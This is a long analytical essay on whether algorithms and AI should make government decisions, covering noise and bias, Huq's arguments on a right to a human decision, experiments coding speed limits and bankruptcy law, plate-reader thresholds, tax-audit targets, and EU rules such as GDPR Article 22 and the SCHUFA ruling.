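A 2021 book by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the management scholar Olivier Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein is about noise, or unwanted variation between decisions. A defendant's sentence can depend on which judge hears the case and, as the Los Angeles Review of Books' review of the book, *Noise*, explains, on the judge's mood or the weather. Conversable Economist's *The Benefits and Dangers of Decision Making by Algorithm* (2025) gives the example of someone who applies a rule differently before and after lunch. An official could not use any of these influences to justify a decision to the person concerned.

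Sunstein (2022), in *Governing by Algorithm?*, argues that algorithms eliminate noise, and so prevent unequal treatment and reduce errors. This is true of a fixed rule or a scoring formula, which always returns the same answer for the same file. But a language model can answer the same question differently on two occasions, and a claimant who words her letter badly may do worse than one with identical facts and a clearer letter.

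The book treats noise and bias as the two parts of error. *Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, a law-review essay, notes that its authors mean bias in the statistical sense, which is an average error in one direction and needn't involve discrimination. If we square each error and take the average, then

average squared error = bias² + noise²

where noise is the standard deviation of the decisions.

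For example, suppose the correct benefit for a certain kind of claimant is €500, and five officials would award €400, €450, €500, €550 and €600. Their average is right, so they have no bias, but their noise is about €71 and their average squared error is 5,000. A program that awards all these claimants €460 has a bias of €40 and no noise, so its average squared error is 1,600, which makes it far more accurate by this measure.

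Suppose 10,000 such people claim and each official handles a fifth of them. The officials underpay 4,000 people by a total of €300,000 and overpay another 4,000 by the same total. The program underpays all 10,000, by a total of €400,000. Which is worse depends on what one cares about. Squaring the errors makes one loss of €100 count as much as four losses of €50, which is sensible if hardship comes mainly from large losses. A campaigner who sees that the state has underpaid every claimant will measure the errors differently.

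An algorithm can also repeat an error against the same person. Someone whom one official wrongly refuses can apply again, and the next official may see the case differently. If the same program handles both applications, it will refuse her twice, and another agency that bought the same product may refuse her too. Officials share prejudices, so their mistakes aren't always independent, but software can make the errors almost perfectly correlated.

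Coglianese and Lai reply that fixing one shared algorithm may be easier than retraining many officials. One correction reaches every office at once, and a mistake that affects thousands of people in the same way leaves a pattern in the records. This seems right, but the advantage begins only after somebody notices the pattern and the agency admits to it. Until then, the mistake harms more people every day. An agency could limit the damage by trying a new algorithm on a small share of its cases first.

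Agencies can also reduce noise without software. If four officials judge a claim independently and the agency averages their judgments, the noise falls by half. The officials can then handle only a quarter as many claims, so this is realistic for a few important decisions but unworkable for millions of tax returns.

### Can an agency measure bias and correct it?

Sunstein accepts that algorithms can encode discrimination if their data or the outcomes they predict reflect it, but he thinks well-constructed algorithms hold great promise for reducing discrimination. An agency can test a program by rerunning old files through it, whereas an official who has already seen a file can't judge it afresh. Huq adds that an agency can correct a program centrally, while expecting thousands of officials to become fairer overnight is wishful thinking.

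However, correcting bias requires a choice about which bias to correct. For example, an agency might have two groups of 1,000 claimants, with 200 cheats in group A and 100 in group B. Its program catches 80% of the cheats in each group, and 20% of its flags in each group fall on honest people, so a flag is equally reliable in both. The program therefore flags 160 cheats and 40 honest people in A, and 80 cheats and 20 honest people in B. But A has 800 honest members and B has 900, so the program wrongly flags 5% of the honest people in A and only 2.2% of those in B. If the agency reduces the false flags in A to 18, honest people in both groups face about the same risk, but then 10% of the flags in A are wrong, compared with 20% in B.

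Huq discusses this conflict in connection with bail and calls it a question of equity, not accuracy. He also points out that returning these decisions to officials wouldn't solve it. The arithmetic applies to anyone who makes mistakes about two groups with different base rates, and officials may make more mistakes. With software, the agency can see the conflict and has to make a choice, which is an improvement if it does so in public.

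An agency can look for bias in its algorithm because it has the model and the data, but the people who suffer from that bias mostly can't. Coglianese and Lai expect people who sue over discrimination by machine learning to "face an uphill climb" in American courts, since claimants will struggle to show that race affected the result. They offer this as reassurance for agencies, but it weakens the argument that algorithmic bias is easier to find.

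*Competing Algorithms*, an article in a University of Chicago law journal, proposes that the state keep some unused data in a "lockbox" and test its official algorithm against rivals on those cases, which none of them would have seen. A group of claimants could then show that a better model exists without learning how the official one works. The article opposes publishing the official algorithm in full, because people who know exactly how it works could tailor their data to suit it. The contest wouldn't reveal a flaw in the records themselves, though, because all the algorithms would be scored against the same wrong answers.

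### Huq's case against a right to a human decision

European law already gives people a version of a right to a human decision, and Huq asks what might justify one. He reasons that humans choose the data and the goal of every machine-learning system, so the right is meaningful only if it requires a person to look at the case after the machine has classified someone. He has in mind frequent decisions with plenty of past data, such as those on welfare and bail, and not most civil or criminal trials.

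Huq thinks that accuracy usually favors algorithms, because machines tend to make fewer errors than people on tasks that both can do. He cites studies in which probation officers who overrode a risk score made the predictions worse, which suggests that adding a human reviewer may not help. If this is generally true, it undermines the popular compromise in which software advises and an official decides. Solove and Matsumi, who are on the opposite side of the debate, also doubt that humans and machines work well together.

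Huq's second group of justifications concerns the individual's wish to take part and to give reasons. He doesn't accept that a human hearing is always more respectful. In a crowded welfare office, an applicant may have to describe her failings to a powerful stranger who dislikes her and rushes to a verdict. Some people would prefer a form on a screen. He also thinks mercy is a poor basis for a right to a human decision, because nobody has a right to mercy.

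Giving reasons is harder for Huq to dismiss. He retells a story from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil about Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost out on federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only when one conscientious person looked into it. Huq would still rather spend money on auditing and improving the system than on letting everyone in her position appeal to a person. He argues that people whom the machine had refused correctly would appeal too, and that reviewers can't reliably tell them from people like Taylor. People with money or education are also more likely to appeal, and when a reviewer wrongly reverses a correct refusal, a needier applicant may miss out on the help.

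This reply is persuasive about predictions but weak on Taylor's problem. The studies Huq cites show that officials do badly when they second-guess a forecast, but checking whether a record is correct is a different task, and a clerk with access to the documents can often do it well. The agency could let a person correct the facts and then run the program again, without letting anyone replace the score with a hunch. Huq also writes that the main question is whether a flawed system classified Taylor, not whether it made an error in her case. That is a sensible way to design a housing programme, but a low average error rate doesn't help Taylor if an error keeps her from getting a home.

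The third group concerns the state's duty to have reasons for its actions and to treat people as individuals. Huq notes that governments often act without giving reasons, as when the US Supreme Court declines to hear a case. He adds that a machine-learning system does have reasons behind it, which people supplied earlier when they chose its goal and data. A critic could reply that reasons for building a system aren't reasons for refusing Catherine Taylor, and Huq's answer seems too quick on this point.

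On individual treatment, Huq distinguishes predicting from blaming. Suppose a laptop shows a blue screen 90% of the time. Its owner, who is out, infers from those odds that the screen is blue now, while a friend walks past and sees that it is. If the screen wasn't blue, the owner was unlucky, but something must have gone wrong with the friend's eyesight. Only the friend's evidence depends on what actually happened. Governments use evidence like the owner's when they require seat belts or vaccinations, and Huq sees no obvious objection to using it to predict who will miss a court date. Punishment is different. If the state fines drivers because people like them usually speed, a driver gains nothing by slowing down, so the fine doesn't deter anyone. In the earlier speeding case, the radar reading resembles the friend's evidence, while the inference that the registered keeper was driving resembles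 the laptop owner's.

Huq concludes that this gives the state a reason to care about individual evidence, since deterrence is the state's concern, but doesn't give the individual a right. But a person whom the state fines on the basis of other people's behaviour has a complaint of her own, whether or not the fine deters anybody. Huq is right, though, that the complaint is about the evidence and not about who evaluates it, because officials can also rely on generalisations and a machine can use individual evidence such as a radar reading.

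The last group of arguments Huq considers concerns side effects. Requiring a human makes it more expensive for the state to use its powers, which might be desirable for armed drones. Human decisions may also keep the law open to gradual change and protect against automation bias. Machine learning could increase the power of governments and large companies over everyone else. Huq takes these worries seriously but doubts that an individual right would help, because it relies on scattered and often vulnerable people to invoke it. Audits, or breaking up concentrations of power, would address the problems more directly. This is probably his best argument, and it leaves open whether a legislature should require human decisions in some areas without creating an individual right to them.

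### A right to a well-calibrated machine

Huq rules out machines where there is nothing suitable to predict. For instance, if no measure captures how much a teacher contributes, an agency shouldn't use software to evaluate teachers. He also rules them out for decisions with an ethical component, which could be a very large exception. A judge deciding on bail has to consider how much risk the public should bear before the state may lock up someone who hasn't been convicted. Huq can keep bail on his list only by separating the prediction from the choice of threshold and leaving that choice to people.

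Where machines are suitable, Huq tentatively suggests "a right to a well-calibrated machine decision". Statisticians call a score calibrated if, say, 30% of the people it rates at 30% do what was predicted. Huq uses the term more broadly, for a system that also avoids flawed training data, meets the usual professional standards, and respects due process, privacy and equality. He admits the details need more work. The right offers little to someone whom a good program gets wrong, but it would have helped people whom a careless agency subjected to a bad one. Huq believes many of the programs in use were bad.

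In The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, Coglianese endorses Huq's argument and goes slightly further. He makes exceptions for fundamental value choices and one-off situations, but he thinks the public's preference for humans may fade. eBay resolves disputes between buyers and sellers automatically, and customers who use this service are apparently more likely to return than those who never had a dispute. People who wait years for a human ruling might well prefer a quick automated one, and he imagines they may one day demand a right to a machine's decision.

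The eBay comparison is helpful on convenience but little else, because a dissatisfied claimant, unlike a dissatisfied customer, can't switch to another welfare state. Huq's claim that machines can't make ethical decisions "any time in the foreseeable future" has become harder to assess since 2020. Current language models can discuss a hard case with some sophistication. Whether this amounts to ethical judgement is disputed, but an argument for human decisions can no longer rely on machines being unable to discuss ethics.

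### Accuracy and authority

Evidence that a program makes fewer mistakes doesn't refute Ford's view that a machine has no right to judge a citizen. A neighbour who could assess tax returns more accurately than the tax office still couldn't send you a bill, because nobody has given her the authority.

Schmitz and Bryson reply that officials who answer to elected politicians may use a program as their tool. Coglianese and Lai think that American courts would accept this. Congress must supply an "intelligible principle" when it hands over power, and courts have accepted phrases as vague as "public interest, convenience, and necessity". A goal written as mathematics is much clearer. But Coglianese and Lai are predicting what judges would allow, while Ford objects that no legislature *should* hand over such power. Huq admits in a footnote that he has no full response to someone who believes that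 the state's legitimacy depends on personal participation, and says that he just doesn't find that belief compelling.

Accuracy still has some bearing on authority. If a court could use a program to jail fewer people before trial without any increase in crime, but refused because a human ought to decide, the extra people in jail would suffer for a principle that most of them never agreed to. Those who defend human judgement on grounds of authority need to say how much of this harm they would accept before letting a program decide. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson seem willing to accept a great deal of it to keep human judges.

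### Setting the rules

Nearly all of the case for algorithms concerns decisions that officials make thousands of times. A parliament setting a speed limit, by contrast, has few similar choices to learn from, no record of which ones were correct, and members who disagree about the goal. Setting the limit therefore fails at least two of Coglianese and Lai's preconditions, and it falls under the exceptions that Huq and Coglianese make for value choices.

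Coglianese and Lai discuss AI systems that would make rules, and think these could be lawful because their goals would have to be stated precisely. But whoever states the goal has already made most of the policy. For example, software could search for the speed limit that best balances deaths against travel time once someone had decided how many hours of driving a life is worth. Calo (2022), in *Modeling Through*, examines using computer models to predict a policy's effects. He warns that this extends a habit of quantifying that "obscures normative judgments", so that such a number may become law as if it were a technical setting.

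In *Human-Centred Mechanism Design with Democratic AI*, Koster and colleagues (2022), most of them at the AI company DeepMind, had people play an online investment game for real money. Players started with unequal sums and chose how much to put into a common fund, which grew and was then shared out. The researchers trained an AI system to design a way of sharing the fund that would win a majority vote. Players then tried the AI's scheme and one designed by humans, and a majority voted for the AI's. It partly made up for the unequal starting sums and gave little to those who contributed little of what they had.

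The experiment shows that software can find a rule that people prefer to some familiar alternatives, and the voters kept the final say. But the researchers chose winning votes as the software's goal, and a scheme can win votes by treating a minority badly. Players could also try both schemes in a short game before voting, which citizens can't do with tax systems. Koster and colleagues say they aren't recommending government by AI.

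Governments have started using language models to review existing regulations. *DOGE Builds AI Tool to Cut 50 Percent of Federal Regulations*, a Washington Post report from July 2025, describes a tool built by President Trump's cost-cutting team. The tool was meant to identify which of about 200,000 federal rules no statute required, with a target of removing half. According to an internal presentation, the housing department had used it to reach decisions on more than 1,000 sections of its regulations in under two weeks. A department employee told the newspaper that the tool had made errors, including wrongly finding that existing rules were based on a misreading of the law. In the same month, Virginia's governor ordered a review in which AI would look for state regulations that were redundant or went beyond what the statute required.

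In *Government by AI?*, ProPublica (2026) reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to write regulations with Google's Gemini model and had already used AI on an unpublished aviation rule. The department's top lawyer reportedly told staff that the rules only had to be good enough. Officials expected Gemini to produce drafts in minutes instead of weeks or months, and staff to check them afterwards.

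These accounts are about plans and speed, and they don't compare the software's work with that of experienced staff, so the evidence that algorithms predict better than officials doesn't support them. Finding rules that no statute requires involves interpreting the statute, so it isn't just clerical work, and an agency may have good reasons to keep a rule it was free not to make. Lawyers who check a draft and members of the public who comment on a proposed rule can correct the software's mistakes if they have time to read the law behind it. If software lets an agency propose hundreds of changes in a month, hardly anyone outside the agency will be able to read them all.

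## Where measurement ends and judgement begins

Scholars of government tried to draw a line like Ford's long before computers existed. In *The Study of Administration* (1887), Woodrow Wilson, then an academic and later US president, argued that administration lies outside politics. In his view, politicians should decide what the government does, and trained officials should carry it out. American parties were still handing out many government jobs as rewards, and Wilson wanted officials chosen for their ability to do the work.

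Wilson's distinction and Ford's are attractive for the same reason. If part of governing is merely technical, a country can leave that part to whoever does it best without giving up control of its aims. Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) explains the problem with this idea. Police officers, teachers and welfare workers have more cases than time, and their rules often conflict or don't fit the case. They cope by developing routines for deciding, for example, which offences to overlook and whose story to check. For the people they deal with, those routines are the policy. If the police never stop anyone driving less than 10 km/h over the limit, the real limit is 10 km/h higher than the posted one.

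Lipsky was writing about people with too much to do. A radar unit doesn't get tired or choose whose story to check, so perhaps sensing can be kept separate from policy even though administration couldn't. But somebody has to program the system that acts on the radar's readings, and that person may face the same choices as the officer by the road.

### One speed limit, 52 programs

Shay, Hartzog and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* They recorded the speed of a commuter's car over an hour's drive and compiled the speed limits along the route. They gave the same data to 52 programmers, who each independently wrote a program to count the violations and issue mock tickets. According to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), the programmers were third-year computer science students at the US military academy at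 West Point and had two weeks to do the work.

The researchers told one group to implement "the letter of the law" and gave another a detailed written specification that a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked.

Some programs issued no tickets, while others issued one for every sensor reading above the limit. In their later article on inefficient enforcement, Hartzog and colleagues say that a typical driver could have received more than 500 tickets in that hour, on a route where at most two police cars were waiting on any given day. At €100 a ticket, the fines for that drive to work would have totaled over €50,000.

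The programmers all had the same record of the car's speed. They had to decide whether ten consecutive readings above the limit counted as ten offences or one, whether a long stretch of speeding was worse than a short one, and whether to ignore small excesses. Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?* mentions that the car went over the limit on hills even with its cruise control set exactly to it, so a careful driver could still have broken the law. The traffic laws left these questions open because lawmakers wrote them for a police officer who takes one reading and writes one ticket.

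Afterwards, the researchers asked the student programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs. According to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013), all but one said no, and she would agree if she could build in a secret exemption for herself. The students may have refused only because they distrusted their own coursework.

A bigger weakness is that the experiment had no comparison group of police officers. Officers also choose their own thresholds, so 52 of them watching the same car might have disagreed too, although it's unlikely that any would have written 500 tickets. The study shows that programming a speed limit involves legal choices, but not that programmers make them less consistently than the police do.

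The programs in the group with the checked specification still varied, but less. This suggests that an agency can settle many of the choices in advance. The researchers wanted people with rule-making authority to make them, and Robohub reports that they warned against leaving outside companies to code laws.

### Do lawyers solve the problem?

In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) asked fifteen teams to turn part of the US Bankruptcy Code into a program that advises debtors. Nine teams consisted only of computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with an advanced law student.

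The passage covers debts from fraud, family support and student loans, which bankruptcy doesn't normally cancel. One person may have all three, so a correct program has to consider each separately. Only two of the fifteen programs did, one from each type of team. Several teams thought the law would forgive a debt from fraud if the debtor enrolled in school, and they built that into their programs. The law students mostly understood the statute, but the programmers misread their outlines and flowcharts, and half of the law students took no part in testing the programs.

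Those were mistakes that a better-run project could have caught. The passage also allows a court to cancel a student loan if repaying it would cause "undue hardship", and testing cannot find the correct way to code that phrase. Most of the teams without a law student asked the user whether she would suffer undue hardship. Five of the six teams with a law student turned the courts' standards into strict rules, because they thought computers were best at applying clear rules. Their programs therefore made the law look harsher than it was, though nobody on those teams had intended this.

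These participants were also students, and professionals with more time might do better. But *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) cites research in which legally trained people coded Australia's Copyright Act and got different results unless they first agreed on the key terms. Even numerical rules can cause problems. *Le Nozze di Giustizia* (2024) describes European traffic regulations with unintended mathematical consequences, and warns that some could have gone unnoticed even if the law had been written as code.

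### The threshold of a plate reader

The speeding experiment took the readings as correct. Real sensors make mistakes, and someone has to decide which mistakes to prefer.

Suppose a police force has a plate reader that checks passing cars against a list of wanted ones. The software can't always tell a B from an 8 on a dirty plate, so it gives each possible match a confidence score and alerts the police when the score is above a threshold. One day it scans 100,000 cars, of which 20 are wanted.

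At a loose threshold, the reader detects 95% of the wanted cars and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, which makes 19 true alerts and about 100 false ones. At a stricter threshold, it detects 80% of the wanted cars and wrongly flags 0.01% of the others, which makes 16 true alerts and about 10 false ones. About 62% of alerts are right at the stricter threshold, compared with 16% at the loose one, but the reader misses three more wanted cars.

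The force has to decide whether finding those three cars is worth 90 more wrongful alerts. The loose threshold is the better choice if

3 × (value of finding a wanted car) > 90 × (harm of a wrongful alert),

in other words, if finding one wanted car matters more than sparing 30 innocent drivers an alert. Engineers can measure the 3 and the 90, but no sensor measures the other two quantities. The value of finding a car depends on why the police want it, since the list might contain a kidnapper's car or one with unpaid parking fines. The harm depends on what officers do next. If they compare the photograph with the list before doing anything else, most of the 90 alerts cost a few seconds of police time. If they stop cars at gunpoint, the same setting means that they threaten up to 90 more innocent drivers a day.

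The choice gets made even if nobody thinks about it, because software comes with a default. Suppose the manufacturer picks the threshold that produces the fewest errors. That is the strict setting, which produces 14, while the loose one produces 101, counting the one wanted car it misses. The manufacturer's engineers have then treated missing a kidnapper as exactly as bad as sending one mistaken alert, though they may believe their decision was purely technical.

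A more accurate reader would make this choice less painful. But even a sensor that makes no mistakes can make a law harsher in practice, as Hartzog and colleagues warn. In a field experiment published by the Cato Institute (2023), an American city automated the detection of households that broke its water-use rules. The share of households fined rose from 0.1% to 14.3%, but violations fell by 17% and the city saved water, so residents may reasonably disagree about whether this was an improvement.

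### Choosing what to predict

A model that scores people is built to predict a target, and the choice of target can matter more than the accuracy of the prediction.

*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2023) estimated that the American tax agency audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else, although it doesn't record taxpayers' race. Much of the gap arose among people who claimed a tax credit for low-paid workers. In simulations, a model that looked for the largest amounts of unpaid tax wouldn't have audited Black claimants of the credit at a higher rate than other claimants. The gap arose largely because the agency gave priority to wrongly claimed credits over other kinds of underpayment.

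In an invented example, one tax return has a 90% chance of containing a $500 error, and another has a 40% chance of containing a $5,000 error. If the agency wants as few fruitless audits as possible, it should audit the first. If it wants to recover the most money, it should audit the second, because the expected recovery is $2,000 instead of $450. The choice depends on the agency's target, even if both predictions are perfectly accurate. The agency might reasonably prefer the smaller case because a simple return takes less staff time to check. But it would then be choosing to spend its effort on low-paid people with simple returns, and it should have to defend that choice.

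The economist Diane Coyle discusses a related problem in Brookings' *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy*. Many policies are compromises, which survive because nobody spells out the aim. A government can lend to businesses in a pandemic without deciding whether it mainly wants to save jobs or get its money back, but it has to decide before a model can rank the applicants. When Britain cancelled school exams during the pandemic, an algorithm produced grades by giving most weight to each school's past results. This prevented grade inflation but disadvantaged excellent pupils in schools that had done badly before.

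Coglianese and Lai see an advantage in having to state the goal. Coyle is more doubtful, because people who disagree about the purpose of prison can still agree on sentencing guidelines, and making them settle the purpose might destroy that agreement. She has a point about legislatures, but her argument is less convincing as a defence of vagueness inside an agency, because the agency's analysts or its supplier will choose the target if the legislature doesn't.

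### Software that structures an official's reasoning

Policy can also enter through software that makes no decisions and contains no AI. Examiners who make the first decision on American disability claims must use the Electronic Claims Analysis Tool (eCAT). Its screens and required fields lead them through the five steps in the regulations, and it then generates the official explanation of their decision.

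Talbert (2026), in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules*, argues that the order of eCAT's screens and the options on them affect how examiners reason. If eCAT has no place for a lawful line of argument, that argument won't appear in the explanation. A court that later reviews the case will see only the explanation, so it can't ask why the examiner left the argument out.

Talbert's evidence about eCAT is fairly thin. The Social Security Administration once changed eCAT so that examiners could no longer rely on a certain numbered rule to direct a decision, but left the regulation unchanged. Talbert takes this as proof that the agency can alter policy through software. But the agency said it wanted to stop examiners from using the rule inadvertently, so the change may only have prevented a mistake. He also gives no figures on how it affected claimants.

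Talbert's example from immigration is stronger. Immigration and Customs Enforcement had a risk tool that could recommend detaining or releasing people, and the agency removed "release" from the options. He cites an estimate that the change halved releases.

Talbert proposes that an agency should treat changes to such software as rule-making, with public notice and comment, if three conditions hold: officials must use the software in decisions about important interests, it limits the lawful ways they can reason, and it shapes the record that courts review. This test is sensible for eCAT, but it would probably miss the plate reader, because the threshold determines whom the police stop without limiting how anyone reasons. Ford's rule has the opposite gap, since it restricts AI and so would not cover eCAT.

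### Four tests for the line

Treating everything the sensor does as measurement therefore mislabels some policy as measurement. At least four other tests could separate measurement from judgement: whether the question is about facts or values, whether the law leaves officials discretion, whether the system perceives the present or predicts what people will do, and how severe and reversible the consequences are. The table applies these tests to a speed camera, a plate alert, a fraud score that selects benefit claims for investigation, and a bail score that estimates whether a defendant will miss a court date.

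| Test | Speed camera | Plate alert | Fraud score | Bail score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact or value? | Fact: the speed. Value: the tolerance | Fact: whether the plate matches. Value: the threshold | Fact: whether the claim is false. Value: how many honest people to investigate | Fact: the chance of a missed court date. Value: how much risk justifies jail |
| Does the law leave discretion? | Little, if the statute fixes the fine | Yes, over whether to stop the car | Yes, over whom to investigate | Yes, a great deal |
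| Perceiving or predicting? | Perceiving | Perceiving | Inferring a past act that nobody saw | Predicting |
| How severe and reversible? | A fine, which the state can refund | Anything from a second look to an armed stop | An inquiry, or a stopped payment that costs someone her home | Jail, which nobody can undo |

Each of the four systems involves both facts and values, so a legislature can't use that distinction to decide which of them to allow. The distinction is more useful for dividing the work between engineers, who can report how many errors a system makes at each setting, and people with authority, who can choose the setting.

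The factual half may still contain human judgement. A fraud score is trained on the cases that investigators chose to pursue. Washington Monthly's *Code of Silence* (2017) describes COMPAS, a risk score that New York used for prisoners. The score included a yes-or-no question about misconduct in addition to the official disciplinary record. When an evaluator changed one prisoner's answer from yes to no, his score fell from 8 to 1 on a ten-point scale. A judge or parole board that saw only the 8 would not have known how much it depended on one answer.

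The discretion test is popular with lawyers. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites Australian commentators who think only prescriptive rules translate readily into code, while provisions that require judgement need a human. Escher and colleagues describe a more gradual version from the legal scholar Harry Surden, who thinks software is better suited to areas of law where officials have less room to reach different conclusions, such as personal income tax. By this test, software can issue fixed fines from speed cameras but shouldn't decide whom to jail before trial.

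But discretion doesn't always call for judgement. A tax agency that can audit whomever it likes may choose some returns by lottery, and few people would complain that the lottery had taken over an official's job. The test also depends on what the legislature has written. If a state passed a law that judges must jail everyone with a bail score above 7, judges would have no discretion left, and the score would pass the test just when it had become most dangerous. Programmers can also get a clear rule wrong, as they did in thirteen of the fifteen bankruptcy programs.

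The distinction between perceiving and predicting fits Ford's own examples best. In *How to Recognize AI Snake Oil*, a 2019 lecture, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan sorted uses of AI into perception, such as recognising faces; automated judgement, such as spotting spam or hate speech; and the prediction of social outcomes, such as who will commit another crime. He thought the progress in perception was genuine, automated judgement was imperfect but improving, and claims to predict social outcomes were fundamentally dubious. More data and better software can help to read a number plate in a photograph, because there is a right answer to find, but whether a defendant will appear in court next month depends partly on things that haven't happened yet.

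The fraud score is hard to place under this test. The claimant has already either lied or told the truth, so there is a fact to discover. But the software only estimates it from her resemblance to people who lied before, and in that respect the score is closer to the bail score than to the camera. The speeding system's estimate of who was driving is hard to place for the same reason.

Narayanan's reasons mainly concern accuracy, so his test is less helpful when the danger comes from accuracy. Software that recognised every face at a protest would be identifying people in the present, and many people would fear it more the better it worked. Conversely, a mediocre forecast may still be better than the guess an official would otherwise make.

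The severity test is based on what happens to the person. In *A Line in the Sand*, Adler, Antoine and Varshney call for a moratorium on AI in criminal justice wherever it would affect someone's liberty or pose a substantial risk of harm. They would rule out software that decides between detention and release, but allow it to summarise case notes or suggest which clients need help most urgently. By this test, a court could use a forecast to send reminders but not to jail anyone. This distinction seems right, and the other tests mostly miss it because they are based on the software instead of its use.

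Banning algorithms based on the severity of the consequences has two weaknesses. Small consequences add up, as they would for the driver with 500 tickets, and a state can refund a fine only if the driver knows how to dispute it. The ban would also forbid a bail score even if the score would keep harmless people out of jail. Adler and colleagues might answer that nobody should experiment on prisoners to find out. That is a good reason to test the tool on old records before using it, but not to reject it permanently.

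Severity is probably the best of the four tests for deciding how much human oversight a system needs. It helps little in deciding who should choose the plate reader's threshold or the tax model's target. The distinction between facts and values works better for that, as long as nobody expects to separate the two completely.

### Does the line have to be sharp?

Ford's defenders can accept most of these difficulties, because a distinction can be real even when some cases are hard to classify. Noon is plainly different from midnight, though nobody can name the minute at which day turns into night. Likewise, reading 61 km/h off a radar unit is plainly different from jailing a person because people like him have missed court dates, even though a fraud score may be hard to place between the two.

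The distinction can help designers even if they know they will never separate the two completely. HYDRA's builders followed it, although a few policy decisions stayed in the system's core. Under the same principle, the plate reader's manufacturer would make the threshold adjustable and publish the error rates at each setting. The police authority or a legislature would then choose a setting in public and explain why.

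California has done something like this for speed cameras. Under AB 645, drivers pay no fine unless they exceed the limit by at least 11 miles per hour, and the Safe Transportation Research and Education Center notes that the bill gives cities little latitude in running the cameras. The cameras measure speed, but elected politicians decided how much speeding to tolerate. An agency could treat the rule for counting offences in the same way, and a tax agency could state in one sentence what it wants its audit model to find.

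This approach works when the choices are few and easy to describe. It would work less well for eCAT, where the wording and order of many screens may each have a small effect, or for a neural network, whose designers can't say what most of its weights do. Legislators can't vote on thousands of details, but they could require the agency to test whether a new version of the software changes the outcomes of old cases, and to announce any changes it finds.

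Ford wants his line to be a ban, but it is easier to defend as a design principle. A designer can work with an unclear boundary, but an official who might break the law by crossing it needs to know where it is. Under a vague ban, a company could market its fraud score as a sensor that "detects" suspicious claims, while a cautious agency might give up a harmless program for sorting its post.

Legislatures often deal with vague boundaries by choosing something easy to check. A voting age of eighteen, for example, is an imperfect test of whether someone is wise enough to vote, but it is easy to apply. A law on automated decisions could similarly require an official to hear the case before anyone is jailed or loses a home or a basic income, whatever software the agency uses. Such a rule would block some good systems and allow some bad ones, and it wouldn't guarantee that the official listened.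 But a claimant could at least tell whether the agency had obeyed it, which she often couldn't do if the law merely required the agency to keep AI out of policy.

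## Where laws and courts have drawn the line

None of the main European or American laws bars AI from policy as broadly as Ford would. Some give people a right to human review. Others allow automation only where officials have no discretion, ban particular uses, or require human oversight of risky systems. Courts have ruled on what the law requires before the state stops a person's benefits, sentences her or pulls her car over, often in cases that didn't involve AI.

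### Contesting, opting out and excluding machines

*The right to human decision*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, distinguishes three forms of this right. A right to contest lets a person appeal a machine's decision to a human reviewer. A right to opt out lets her choose a human decision-maker instead of a machine. A right to exclude keeps machines out of certain kinds of decisions, whatever she prefers.

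The form of protection matters a great deal to someone claiming a disability benefit. If she can only contest a decision, the program may refuse her claim first, and she may have no money until an official has considered her appeal. If she can opt out, she has to know in advance that a program will handle her claim and guess whether an official would treat her better. Excluding programs from the decision requires nothing of her, but it denies a quick automated answer to claimants who want one. Huq objects that an individual right relies on scattered and often vulnerable people to invoke it. That objection therefore applies to contesting and opting out, but not to exclusion.

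*From digital rights to international human rights*, a paper from the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI, reports that the African Union, Canada, China, the EU, the United States and others have endorsed a right to a human decision. Together they govern most of the world's population. But many of these endorsements are in ethics guidelines, which nobody can enforce in court. The paper's firmer examples are China's 2021 law on personal information, which lets people demand an explanation of an automated decision and reject it, and consumer laws in several American states that grant similar rights. The state laws mostly apply to companies, though, so they are little help to someone contesting a welfare office's decision.

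### When a score is itself the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises the decision. In the contract and consent cases, the person has the right to human intervention, to give their side and to contest the decision. When a law authorises the decision, Article 22 requires only that the law contain suitable safeguards, and it doesn't expressly list human review among them. A government can therefore automate benefit decisions by passing a law that allows it.

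Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so organisations could seemingly avoid it by having a person sign off on a program's recommendation. In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice partly closed this gap in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. The agency argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court rejected this argument. Accepting it would have left her with nobody to question, because the lender didn't know how the score worked and SCHUFA, which did, would not have counted as making the decision.

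The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. The judges also read Article 22 as a general prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it. Some of its exceptions allow automated decisions but give people a right to contest them.

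This ruling partly supports Ford's view that a recommendation is effectively a decision, but the judges said that depends on what the recipient does with the score. Anyone enforcing the ruling against an agency would need records of how often officials depart from the score, and the court gave no figure for how often is enough. Those records also wouldn't show whether officials had checked the cases themselves. If officials depart from a fraud score in 2 cases out of 1,000, they may be signing without looking, or they may have checked every case and found the score right 998 times.

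In 2025 the same court decided a case about such a score from the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A phone company had refused a woman a contract worth about €10 a month. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the agency had used her data to reach its result, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. However, *Contestable Black Boxes* (2020) points out that an explanation of how software works may not show whether it followed the applicable rules. A claimant might learn that her savings reduced her benefit and still not know whether the statute allows the benefits agency to count them.

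In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The new version would state when automated decisions are allowed, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. It would also allow a company to treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, welcomed a draft by the member states that appeared to drop the change.

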